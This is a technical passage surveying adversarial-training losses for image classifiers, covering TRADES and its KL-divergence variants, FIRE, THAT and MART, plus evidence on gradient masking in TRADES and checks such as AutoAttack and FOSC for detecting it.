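As the decomposition of robust error suggests, the larger weight increased natural error by 3.7 points and reduced measured boundary error by 11.2, so robust error fell by 7.5 points. The PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues had 47.04% accuracy under the same attack and 87.30% on clean images. TRADES was slightly better on both measures at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=6$, its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher than that of PGD-AT, and its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Different groups trained these networks in separate runs, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

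Extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy of the $\beta=6$ network only from 56.61% to 56.43%, but stronger kinds of attack lowered it further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues published the network and kept a leaderboard of attacks on it. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 53.08%, and the best entry, from December 2020, reduced it to 52.92%. The original figure was therefore about 3.7 points too high, a small correction compared with those for logit pairing. Some older attacks on the leaderboard left accuracy above 81%.

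TRADES also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, against 1,995 submissions. The organisers tested each defence on Tiny ImageNet with the competition's five best untargeted attacks. Attackers could see only the predicted label, and a defence's score was the average size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it. TRADES beat the runner-up by 11.41% on this score. The result is useful independent evidence because other people designed the attacks. But the challenge measured perturbations by Euclidean length and gave attackers no gradients, so it provides little evidence about the 8/255 setting with full access to the network.

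### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the clean and perturbed outputs gives a different penalty. Zhang and colleagues mention this option, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses it, replacing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$.

For the example pair, reversing the direction changes the divergence only from 0.194 to 0.227. The difference is larger when the attack raises the probability of a class that was near zero on the clean image. If the clean output is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the perturbed output is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), the usual divergence is 0.62 and the reversed one is 1.57. The reversed divergence weights each class by its probability on the perturbed image, so it increases sharply when a new rival class appears, whereas the usual one weights classes by their clean probability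 and mainly measures the loss of confidence in the original class. A robust classifier needs to avoid both changes, and it isn't obvious which direction should work better.

### Which output the penalty moves

The penalty trains the network's outputs on both the clean and the perturbed image. *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) writes the penalty's gradient as a sum of two parts, one through each output with the other output held constant.

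The gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is $q-p$, or (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05) in the example. A descent step therefore raises the true class's logit and lowers the other two, as ordinary training would with the clean output as the label.

For the clean logits, the gradient for class $j$ is

$$p_j\Big(\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

which gives (0.22, −0.18, −0.04). A descent step now *lowers* the true class's logit on the clean image, because making the network less confident there also brings the two outputs together. The clean cross-entropy pushes the other way, with a gradient of −0.20 for that logit. At $\beta=6$, however, the penalty contributes 1.32, more than six times as much. For this image, the overall effect on the clean logits is to reduce confidence in the right answer. This probably explains some of the clean accuracy that TRADES loses.

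One variant is to freeze the clean output, so that the penalty only pulls the perturbed output towards it. The clean output then acts as a fixed teacher, much as in distillation.

### Decoupled KL

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, turned this division of labour into a new loss. They proved that the KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum

$$\tfrac14\sum_{j,k}p_jp_k\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]^2-\sum_j p_j\ln q_j$$

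where $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and perturbed logits. The equivalence holds if the weights $p_jp_k$ and the logits $z'$ stay frozen in the first term, and $p$ stays frozen in the second. The first term then moves only the clean logits and the second only the perturbed ones.

The first term resembles the penalty in adversarial logit pairing, since both square the differences between clean and perturbed logits. But the first term compares the logit gaps between pairs of classes, so adding a constant to all the logits has no effect. It also gives most weight to pairs of classes with high predicted probabilities.

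Cui and colleagues first let the squared term move the perturbed logits as well as the clean ones. This matters most in distillation, where the clean output comes from a frozen teacher and the squared term would otherwise have no effect on training. Second, they compute the weights $p_jp_k$ from the average output over all training images with the same label, instead of from the output for a single image. If the network misclassifies an image, that image's output gives the largest weights to the wrong class, and the average is more likely to favour the right one.

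The changes were tested on CIFAR-100 with a strong version of TRADES as the baseline. This version gradually increased the perturbation budget and added adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains the network to withstand small changes to its own weights. With ordinary KL divergence, accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.29%. The decoupled form gave 30.20%, as expected from an equivalent loss. Letting the squared term move both sets of logits raised accuracy to 30.42%. Nearly all the gain came with the class averages, which raised it to 31.91%.

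The reason for the gain is less certain. Relative to the cross-entropy term, the final loss gives the squared term four times the weight that the KL divergence gives it. It also computes the class averages from outputs softened by dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 before softmax. With a temperature of 1, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 31.35%, but clean accuracy fell to 59.99%, below the baseline's 62.87%. The size of the improvement in clean accuracy is also unclear, because Cui and colleagues report 65.76% in some tables and 63.40% in others for what appears to be the same setting.

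The split lets each part have its own weight, which is useful in practice. Raising the weight of the squared term from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points. The same change to the cross-entropy term lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6. This is consistent with the gradients above, since only the squared term moves the clean logits.

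A follow-up by the same group, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, keeps the class averages and revises the other change. Cui, Zhu and colleagues report that the revision helps training converge, particularly for classes with high predicted scores, and that the method achieves record robustness on RobustBench. However, their code page, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler (DKL) Divergence Loss*, dates the record to May 2023, the month the original paper appeared, so the result may not be separate evidence for the newer version.

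### Fisher–Rao distance

Another option is to replace KL divergence with a true distance. In *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, Marine Picot and colleagues used the square of the Fisher–Rao distance,

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}\Big)$$

and called the resulting method FIRE. This distance never exceeds $\pi$, whereas KL divergence grows without limit when the perturbed output gives almost no probability to a class that the clean output considers likely. For small changes the two penalties nearly agree, because the KL divergence is then about half the squared distance. In the example, half the squared distance is 0.209, compared with a KL divergence of 0.194.

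Part of the argument for the change came from a toy problem with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier. Varying the penalty weight allowed FIRE to reach every optimal combination of clean and robust accuracy, while TRADES missed some of them.

On CIFAR-10, Picot and colleagues trained FIRE and TRADES five times each with the same network and settings. FIRE averaged 51.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and TRADES 50.47%, with almost equal clean accuracy. When they retrained TRADES for a separate comparison with other published methods, it reached 52.12% under AutoAttack, higher than FIRE. Its clean accuracy was 84.79%, compared with 85.98% for FIRE. FIRE may therefore balance the two accuracies slightly better, but these results do not show that it is more robust than a well-trained TRADES network.

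The two methods also used different weights, 12 on the squared distance for FIRE and 6 on the KL divergence for TRADES. According to the published formulas, the penalty on the example pair is 5.02 for FIRE and 1.17 for TRADES, so the comparison changes both the strength and the shape of the penalty.

The table gives the AutoAttack results for these replacements, all at 8/255. In the rows with generated images, Cui and colleagues changed only the KL term of an existing training recipe, so these rows best isolate the effect of their loss.

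| Replacement for KL | Data | Clean accuracy, KL → new | AutoAttack, KL → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher–Rao, same settings | CIFAR-10 | 85.84% → 85.98% | 50.47% → 51.45% |
| Fisher–Rao, TRADES retrained separately | CIFAR-10 | 84.79% → 85.98% | 52.12% → 51.45% |
| Decoupled KL with both changes | CIFAR-100 | 62.87% → 63.40% or 65.76% | 30.29% → 31.91% |
| Decoupled KL with both changes | CIFAR-10 and 20 million generated images | 92.44% → 92.16% | 67.31% → 67.75% |
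| Decoupled KL with both changes | CIFAR-100 and 50 million generated images | 72.58% → 73.85% | 38.83% → 39.18% |

With the extra data, the decoupled loss gained less than half a point on either dataset. Under AutoAttack, the new losses in the first and fourth rows differ by about 16 points, but the KL baselines in those rows differ by almost 17, so neither replacement explains the gap.

### Problems with many classes

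On ImageNet, the KL divergence sums a term for each of the 1,000 classes. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, found that TRADES was unstable there and did not converge. They blamed the long tail of classes with tiny probabilities. These classes hardly affect the prediction, but they argued that nearly a thousand of them together dominate the penalty. They also argued that very small values of $q_i$ in the denominator make the loss most sensitive to the least likely classes.

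The first part of this explanation is plausible if the tail holds a lot of probability in total. Each term is weighted by $p_i$, so a thousand unlikely classes cannot contribute much when the network gives one class 99% probability. On ImageNet, though, adversarially trained networks often have low confidence in their predictions. The argument about small denominators is weaker, because after softmax the gradient with respect to a perturbed logit is $q_i-p_i$, which is tiny when both probabilities are tiny.

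An alternative, two-head adversarial training (THAT), compares internal features instead of class probabilities, so the number of classes no longer affects the comparison. One head of the network classifies the perturbed image, with the true label as its target. The other head produces a list of 128 numbers describing the image. The loss pulls this list towards the one that a separate, frozen network produces for the clean image, and pushes it away from the lists for other images.

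Wu and colleagues tested THAT with targeted attacks at 16/255, as in the logit-pairing experiments on ImageNet. Compared with standard adversarial training, it raised a ResNet-152's accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD from 42.14% to 44.22%, and its clean accuracy from 57.61% to 60.38%. These gains are modest, and targeted PGD is an easier test than AutoAttack. The results also don't establish why TRADES failed, because THAT changes much more than the treatment of unlikely classes.

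### Additions to the penalty and recent variants

Some methods keep the KL term and add another. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) randomly alters each training image in two ways, such as with different crops, and attacks both versions. It adds to the TRADES loss a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the model's outputs on the two attacked images.

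In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design machine-learning methods, an agent running Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote its own variant of TRADES:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+w\,\mathrm{CE}(q,y)+6w\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad w=1-q_y$$

This reverses the KL divergence and adds a labelled loss on the perturbed image. The weight $w$ is large when the model assigns a low probability to the perturbed image's true class, so training concentrates on images where the attack is succeeding. For the example pair, $w$ is 0.5 and the total is 1.25. The components are familiar, and the agent describes the weighting in its notes as a generalisation of MART, an earlier method.

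In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved the KL divergence from the training loss to the attack. They were concerned about perturbations that raise the loss without changing the predicted class. One of their methods, single point perturbation (SPP), looks for perturbations that maximise the sum of the cross-entropy with the label and the KL divergence from the clean output. Their algorithm then trains on the clean and perturbed images with ordinary cross-entropy. Their other method, structured confidence perturbation (SCP), replaces the iterative attack with one step along the direction in which the output distribution changes fastest.

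On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Wei and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracies of 64.93% for TRADES, 70.15% for SPP and 70.47% for SCP. These figures can't be compared directly with the much lower ones elsewhere in this section, because Wei and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, whereas changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74. The TRADES baseline therefore scores well above its usual level. They present the comparison between PGD-AT, TRADES and SPP as a test of cross-entropy, KL divergence and their sum as attack losses, but TRADES also uses a different loss for the weight update, so the attack may not account for the whole gain.

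## Why the TRADES penalty usually holds, and when it masks gradients

TRADES and adversarial logit pairing (ALP) both train a network to give similar outputs on clean and perturbed images. Longer attacks removed nearly all the robustness of the released ALP model, whereas the published TRADES network lost only about 3.5 points when AutoAttack replaced 20-step PGD. ALP soon became a less common baseline. Kanai and colleagues compared their method with TRADES rather than ALP because TRADES performed better. A few papers still built on ALP, including *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020), which reports gains of one or two points over ALP.

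Like ALP, however, TRADES can mask gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that some runs do and others do not, even when only the random seed differs.

### How the two methods differ

The ALP settings for CIFAR-10 in the last row come from networks that Mosbach and colleagues trained.

| | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
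| What the training attack maximises | cross-entropy with the true label | KL divergence from the clean output |
| Targeted training attack | yes on ImageNet | no |
| Penalty | squared distance between logits | KL divergence between probabilities |
| Labelled loss on perturbed images | in the recommended version, but not in the released model | no |
| Training attack on CIFAR-10 | ten steps of 2/255, budget 16/255 | ten steps of 0.007, budget 0.031 |

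In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang and colleagues say TRADES differs fundamentally from adversarial logit pairing (ALP) in having a theoretical guarantee and in using an attack that maximises the penalty itself. The guarantee explains little, because it covers only two classes and the KL version used in practice does not satisfy its conditions. The choice of attack seems more important, because ALP penalises the change in the logits that its attack finds, which may not be the largest.

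But the most direct test of this difference favours the ALP-style attack. Li and colleagues kept the TRADES penalty and replaced the KL attack with ten-step PGD on the label. On CIFAR-100, in a setting where most ordinary TRADES runs masked gradients, the modified version showed almost no masking. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.98%, about the same as the 20.09% of ordinary runs without masking, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 50.26% compared with 53.42%.

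Mosbach and colleagues compared training on targeted and untargeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When half of each batch was adversarial, untargeted attacks gave more robust networks. Accuracy under attack was 20.1% with logit pairing and 17.9% without it, compared with 13.5% and 9.4% for targeted attacks. When they trained only on adversarial images, without pairing, targeted attacks did better, at 16.3% against 12.5%. However, the untargeted network had a clean accuracy of only 19.6%, so it had probably trained poorly.

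In the same study, Mosbach and colleagues trained networks on clean labels plus the pairing term, which is close to the structure of TRADES. Under their strongest attacks, these networks did slightly better than PGD-AT on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the same method kept only 1.4% accuracy, even with untargeted training attacks. Adding a labelled loss on perturbed images raised this to 20.1%. A penalty that does not use the label can therefore work with ten classes but fail with 200, and targeted training attacks are not the only reason for the failure.

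The choice between logits and probabilities is harder to judge. ALP beat virtual adversarial training in Kannan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, but virtual adversarial training uses KL divergence in both its attack and its penalty, so the two methods differed in more than the distance they penalized. The comparison also relied on attacks that later proved too weak for such losses.

Shrinking the logits lowers the TRADES penalty almost as much as the ALP penalty. In the three-class example from the opening section, halving every logit cuts the KL divergence from 0.194 to 0.057, a factor of 3.4, while the ALP penalty falls by a factor of 4. Both methods rely on the labelled loss to prevent this shrinkage, so the use of probabilities cannot by itself explain why TRADES held up better.

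The effect of the training attack's strength is conjecture, because Mosbach and colleagues did not vary it. A weak attack leaves more places where the output can change without raising the training loss. The attack used to train the ALP networks takes ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 1.25 times the budget, while the TRADES steps add up to about 2.3 times the budget. If the ALP attack starts from a random point, some pixels cannot cross from one limit to the other.

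### Fitting random labels

TRADES also has an advantage in optimisation. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random classes, so that a network could fit them only by memorising each image. They trained wide residual networks at 8/255, using either PGD-AT or TRADES with $\beta=6$.

PGD-AT failed to converge, while TRADES reached 99.80% training accuracy on clean images and 99.55% under ten-step PGD. Test accuracy was about 10%, as expected from guessing. The same contrast appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures, and with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Larger networks, other optimisers and different learning rates did not make PGD-AT converge. It converged at a budget of 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above.

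Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the two methods learn. The clean cross-entropy dominates early training, so TRADES memorises the clean images first. For about 25 epochs, clean accuracy rises while robust accuracy does not. The KL gradient then grows, and the network extends its memorised answers to the perturbed images. PGD-AT, by contrast, has to fit random labels on images that change whenever the network does.

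They formalise this with a bound on how much the gradient can change between two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Let $J$ be the PGD-AT loss on one image and $L$ the clean cross-entropy. If moving the image by a distance $d$ changes the weight gradient of $L$ by at most $Kd$, then

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\le\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\epsilon K$$

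As the two settings approach each other, the first term on the right becomes small, but $2\epsilon K$ does not. The gradient of $J$ may therefore jump, because a small change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst. The upper bound allows such jumps but doesn't show that they occur, so Dong and colleagues also measured the gradients around the initial weights. The PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly, while the TRADES gradient changed about as smoothly as that of clean cross-entropy. They derive a similar bound for TRADES in their appendix, but its constant is not comparable with $K$.

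In a further experiment, PGD-AT also converged on random labels when training began with clean cross-entropy and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss. The clean loss therefore makes optimisation easier, which helps to explain why TRADES trains reliably in difficult settings. At a budget of 64/255 with the correct labels, PGD-AT did not converge, while TRADES reached about 50% training accuracy.

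The 99.55% figure may overstate how well TRADES had memorised the perturbed images, since it comes from ten-step PGD alone. A network can also score highly under that attack by becoming hard to attack with gradients.

### Same settings, different seeds

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, with $\beta=3$, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. After each of 200 epochs, they measured accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) and kept the best checkpoint. The table shows two runs that differ only in the random seed.

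| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD-CE | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD-10 than the regular one, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack was the weakest part of AutoAttack on the regular network and by far the strongest on the unstable one, which suggests gradient masking. Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 makes the problem worse, because it favours epochs in which PGD fails.

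To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points.

| Batch size | Learning rate | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=3$ | $\beta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 1/10 |
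| 256 | 0.1 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 0/10 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

Small batches and high learning rates make weight updates noisier, so it is not surprising that they increase masking. It is less intuitive that a low $\beta$, which weakens the penalty on differences in output, also increases it. One possible reason is that when $\beta$ is low, the clean loss can push the network towards sharp, accurate predictions, and a jagged surface allows such predictions while the attack measures little divergence. The higher clean accuracy of the unstable run fits this idea, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

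The number of classes also seems to matter. With a batch size of 256 on CIFAR-10, only one of six runs was unstable at $\beta=1$, and none was at 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs were unstable at $\beta=1$, all three at $\beta=3$ and none of three at $\beta=6$. The usual setting for TRADES, CIFAR-10 with $\beta=6$, is therefore among the safest, which probably explains why the published network held up so well.

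A constant learning rate is unusual in this field, and it may exaggerate the problem at $\beta=3$. When Li and colleagues lowered the rate at epochs 100 and 150, all three runs at $\beta=3$ were stable. If the rate of instability were still 70%, the probability of three stable runs would be under 3%. At $\beta=1$, all three runs were still unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

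An earlier result suggests that the problem is not limited to one group's code. On SVHN, the TRADES network of Dong and colleagues kept 59.50% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 40.36% under AutoAttack. Their PGD-AT network scored 54.51% and 46.61%, so AutoAttack reversed the ranking. They were studying overfitting and did not discuss the gap. It appeared with only ten classes and an initial learning rate of 0.01, so neither condition guarantees a reliable score.

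### Detecting a stuck attack

Li and colleagues used two measures to find out when masking begins. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further an attack could raise the loss within the budget, judging by the slope at the point where it stopped. If $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\nabla\ell(x^k)\big\rangle=\epsilon\|\nabla\ell(x^k)\|_1-\big\langle x^k-x,\nabla\ell(x^k)\big\rangle$$

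For a single pixel with a budget of 8 and a slope of +2, FOSC is $16-16=0$ if the attack has already raised the pixel by 8, because no allowed move would increase the loss further. If the attack has lowered the pixel by 8, FOSC is $16+16=32$. A high value means the attack stopped where the slope still pointed to a higher loss.

FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it can reveal a jagged loss surface but not the vanishing gradients that very large logits cause.

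Step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS) compares the signs of the pixel gradients at every pair of attack steps. It equals 1 if the signs are the same at every step. If no gradient entry is zero, it is the share of pixels whose signs agree minus the share whose signs differ, so 0.5 means 75% agree. A low value suggests that the attack keeps changing direction on a rough loss surface.

In the unstable run, FOSC rose and SGCS fell sharply in the same epoch, and plots of the loss around the images were much more jagged than in the regular run. PGD-10 accuracy, the usual validation score, hardly moved, so anyone tracking it alone would have missed the change.

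### The proposed cause

Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the KL attack and the KL penalty working against each other. The network can lower the penalty by becoming robust or by shaping the loss surface so that gradient steps no longer find large differences in its output. They describe the second as overfitting to gradient-based attacks.

The training records fit this account. When FOSC rose, the gap between clean training accuracy and accuracy on the attacked training images suddenly shrank. In some epochs it became negative, meaning the attacked images were easier to classify than the originals. A working attack should lower accuracy on average, even if it ignores the label.

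In one run, the trouble began at epoch 102, when the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches while that of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady. At the same steps, the direction of the full gradient changed sharply between the start and end of the weight update. Dong and colleagues measured smooth TRADES gradients, but this is compatible with their result because they examined the initial weights, where the KL term still has little influence.

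The strongest evidence is that replacing the KL attack with a label-based one largely removed the instability. This shows that the KL attack contributes to the problem, but not exactly how. Smoothing the loss with respect to the weights, using adversarial weight perturbation, did not help. All ten runs were unstable at $\beta=3$ with the perturbation, compared with seven of ten without it.

### Runs that recover, and a remedy

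Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. In one, FOSC dropped to almost zero at epoch 142, and clean training accuracy dipped at the same time. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the jagged region.

Their remedy tries to cause such an update deliberately. After each epoch, they compute FOSC on the validation images, which adds little computation because PGD-10 already runs on those images. If FOSC exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never select a checkpoint whose FOSC is above the threshold.

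| CIFAR-100, $\beta=3$ | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular runs | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable runs | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Same seeds as the unstable runs, with the remedy | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The remedy restored robustness to the level of a regular run but lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. Li and colleagues did not report separate results for the noise and the checkpoint rule, so part of the improvement may come from rejecting bad checkpoints. In the run they plotted, however, FOSC returned to normal after the noise.

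Dong and colleagues may have found another remedy by accident. They added a penalty that keeps each prediction close to a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. On SVHN, this raised the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack from 40.36% to 51.45%, while accuracy under PGD-10 barely changed.

### Checks before trusting a PGD score

Researchers who train a network with TRADES need to run AutoAttack, or at least Square Attack, on the checkpoint they intend to report. In the regular CIFAR-100 runs, accuracy was about 4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, and in the unstable runs it was about 15 points lower. A sample of 1,000 test images is enough to detect such a difference, since the standard error at 20% accuracy is about 1.3 points.

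Running PGD for longer is not an adequate substitute for AutoAttack. On SVHN, the TRADES network of Dong and colleagues still had 52.78% accuracy after 1,000 PGD steps, 12 points more than under AutoAttack. Perturbations made on another network are also a weak check, because they can fail even when the target network masks its gradients. ALP kept 46.7% accuracy against such perturbations on ImageNet.

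During training, FOSC and the gap between clean and adversarial training accuracy can give an early warning of gradient masking. If FOSC rises suddenly, or attacked images become easier to classify than clean ones, it is worth running Square Attack on that checkpoint before selecting it.

These checks have to cover every seed, including those at $\beta=6$. Ten stable runs out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

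## MART: giving misclassified examples more weight

TRADES applies the same penalty to every training image, including those the network already gets wrong. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) argued in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that these images need different treatment. Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), trains on labelled adversarial examples and adds the KL term from TRADES. It gives this term more weight on images where the network assigns the correct class a low probability. MART beat TRADES by several points under PGD, but the released models did worse than comparable TRADES models under AutoAttack.

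### The preliminary experiment

Researchers normally define an adversarial example as a perturbed version of a correctly classified input. But during adversarial training, the network misclassifies many images before any attack, and PGD-AT perturbs these images and treats them like the rest. Wang and colleagues call the resulting examples "undefined". Their case for changing the training depends on an experiment, because the definition alone is not a reason to change it. A misclassified image counts towards robust error whatever the attack does.

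Wang et al. trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. It misclassified 13% of the clean training images, about 6,500. They took these images and an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, changing the treatment of one set at a time, and measured test accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Change in training | Effect if applied to misclassified images | Effect if applied to correctly classified images |
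|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Robustness drops sharply | Robustness drops slightly |
| One-step FGSM instead of PGD | Almost no effect | Robustness tends to drop |
| KL penalty added to the loss | Clear improvement | Smaller improvement |

The first two changes affect the inner maximisation, and the third affects the outer minimisation. Wang and colleagues concluded that, for misclassified images, the loss matters much more than the strength of the attack.

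But the images that a trained network gets wrong are also the hardest ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of misclassification from that of difficulty. Comparing them with images that the network only just got right would have been more informative.

### From error counts to a loss

Write $h(x)$ for the predicted class and $\hat x$ for the perturbed copy of $x$. For a correctly classified image, Wang and colleagues count an error when $h(\hat x)\ne y$, as usual. For a misclassified image, they add a second count when the perturbation changes the prediction. Over $n$ images, this gives

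$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbf 1\{h(\hat x_i)\ne y_i\}+\mathbf 1\{h(x_i)\ne h(\hat x_i)\}\cdot\mathbf 1\{h(x_i)\ne y_i\}\Big]$$

The MART paper argues that when the network misclassifies the clean image, fitting the label on the perturbed copy may be too hard, so training should at least make the output stable under perturbation. Correctly classified images don't need a separate count of changed predictions, because for them a changed prediction is always wrong.

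The extra term is odd as a count of errors, because an attacker who only needs the prediction to be wrong could return a misclassified image unchanged, which makes the term zero. The term becomes useful only with a surrogate loss, since an attack that maximizes cross-entropy keeps changing the image after the prediction is wrong.

Each of the three indicators gets its own surrogate. Let $p$ be the network's output on the clean image and $q$ its output on the perturbed copy. For the first indicator, Wang and colleagues use a boosted cross-entropy (BCE):

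$$\mathrm{BCE}(q,y)=-\ln q_y-\ln\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}q_k\Big)$$

The first term of MART's boosted cross-entropy is the usual cross-entropy, and the second, the boost, penalises the strongest wrong class. Wang et al. argue that adversarial examples complicate the decision boundary and therefore require a stronger classifier, but they describe the boost as a simple choice that worked in their experiments. With two classes the terms are equal, so the boost doubles the cross-entropy. With more classes, the boost is never larger than the first term.

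The second indicator becomes the KL divergence from TRADES. The third, which records whether the clean prediction is wrong, becomes $1-p_y$, because training can't optimise a yes-or-no condition directly. The full loss for one image is

$$\mathrm{BCE}(q,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\,(1-p_y)$$

The attack is ten-step PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy, as in PGD-AT. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 in their main experiments.

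### Two examples

In the running three-class example, the first class is correct, and the model outputs (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) on the clean image and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on the perturbed copy. The boosted cross-entropy is $-\ln0.5-\ln0.6=0.693+0.511=1.20$. The KL divergence is 0.194 and its weight is $1-0.8=0.2$, so at $\lambda=5$ the penalty is $5\times0.194\times0.2=0.19$.

Now suppose the network misclassifies the clean image, with outputs of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) before the attack and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) after it. The KL divergence is slightly smaller, at 0.157, but the weight rises to 0.7 and the penalty almost triples to 0.55. The boosted cross-entropy rises by a larger factor, to 3.91, so the penalty's share of the total falls slightly, from 14% to 12%. Most of the extra emphasis on this image comes from the boosted cross-entropy.

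The weight is one minus the probability the network gives the true class, so a correctly classified image can have a larger weight than a misclassified one. For example, an image classified correctly with a probability of 0.4 has a weight of 0.6, while a misclassified image with a true-class probability of 0.45 has a weight of 0.55.

### Comparison with TRADES

| | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled loss | Cross-entropy on the clean image | Boosted cross-entropy on the perturbed copy |
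| Weight on the KL term | $\beta$ for every image | $\lambda(1-p_y)$, different for each image |
| Training attack maximises | KL divergence from the clean output | Cross-entropy with the true label |

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) presents MART as a response to a weakness of TRADES, which pulls the clean and perturbed outputs together even when the clean prediction is wrong. But MART puts its largest KL weights on those same images. It avoids reinforcing wrong answers because it also applies a labelled loss to every perturbed copy, which TRADES does not. In the misclassified example above, the KL penalty also helps, because matching the clean output would raise the true class's probability from 0.1 to 0.3.

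MART has no cross-entropy on the clean image, so the clean output affects the loss only through the KL term and its weight. The weight falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, so it acts as a mild loss on the clean label. In the correctly classified example, the KL divergence contributes 0.22 to the gradient for the true class's clean logit and the weight contributes −0.16, so the two mostly cancel. With TRADES at $\beta=6$, the KL term far outweighed the clean cross-entropy on the same image. MART does less than TRADES to reduce confidence on this clean image, but it has no term that strongly raises it. Its clean accuracy depends mostly on what the network learns from perturbed images.

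MART had lower clean accuracy than PGD-AT, by an amount that varied with the network. With a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues report 83.07% for MART, 82.90% for TRADES and 84.44% for PGD-AT. With a WRN-34-10, MART and TRADES were almost equal at about 84.2%, and PGD-AT reached 87.30%. With extra unlabelled images, MART was 3.4 points less accurate than a method that uses the TRADES loss.

### Ablations

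Wang and colleagues tested each part of the loss by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda=6$ and attacking it with 20-step PGD.

- Removing the weight $1-p_y$, the KL term or both lowered robustness. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after epoch 80.
- Ordinary cross-entropy in place of the boosted version lowered robustness throughout.
- Moving the boosted loss to the clean images, which makes MART more like TRADES, led to severe overfitting late in training.
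- Attacking the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy brought no benefit.
- Robustness rose steadily as they applied the weighted penalty to 0%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images.
- For values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 50, MART was more robust than TRADES and less sensitive to the choice.

The MART paper presents the fifth result as evidence for treating misclassified images differently. But the images were chosen at random, so the result shows only that the penalty helps. The first result is a better test of the weighting, although removing the weight also makes the KL term stronger overall.

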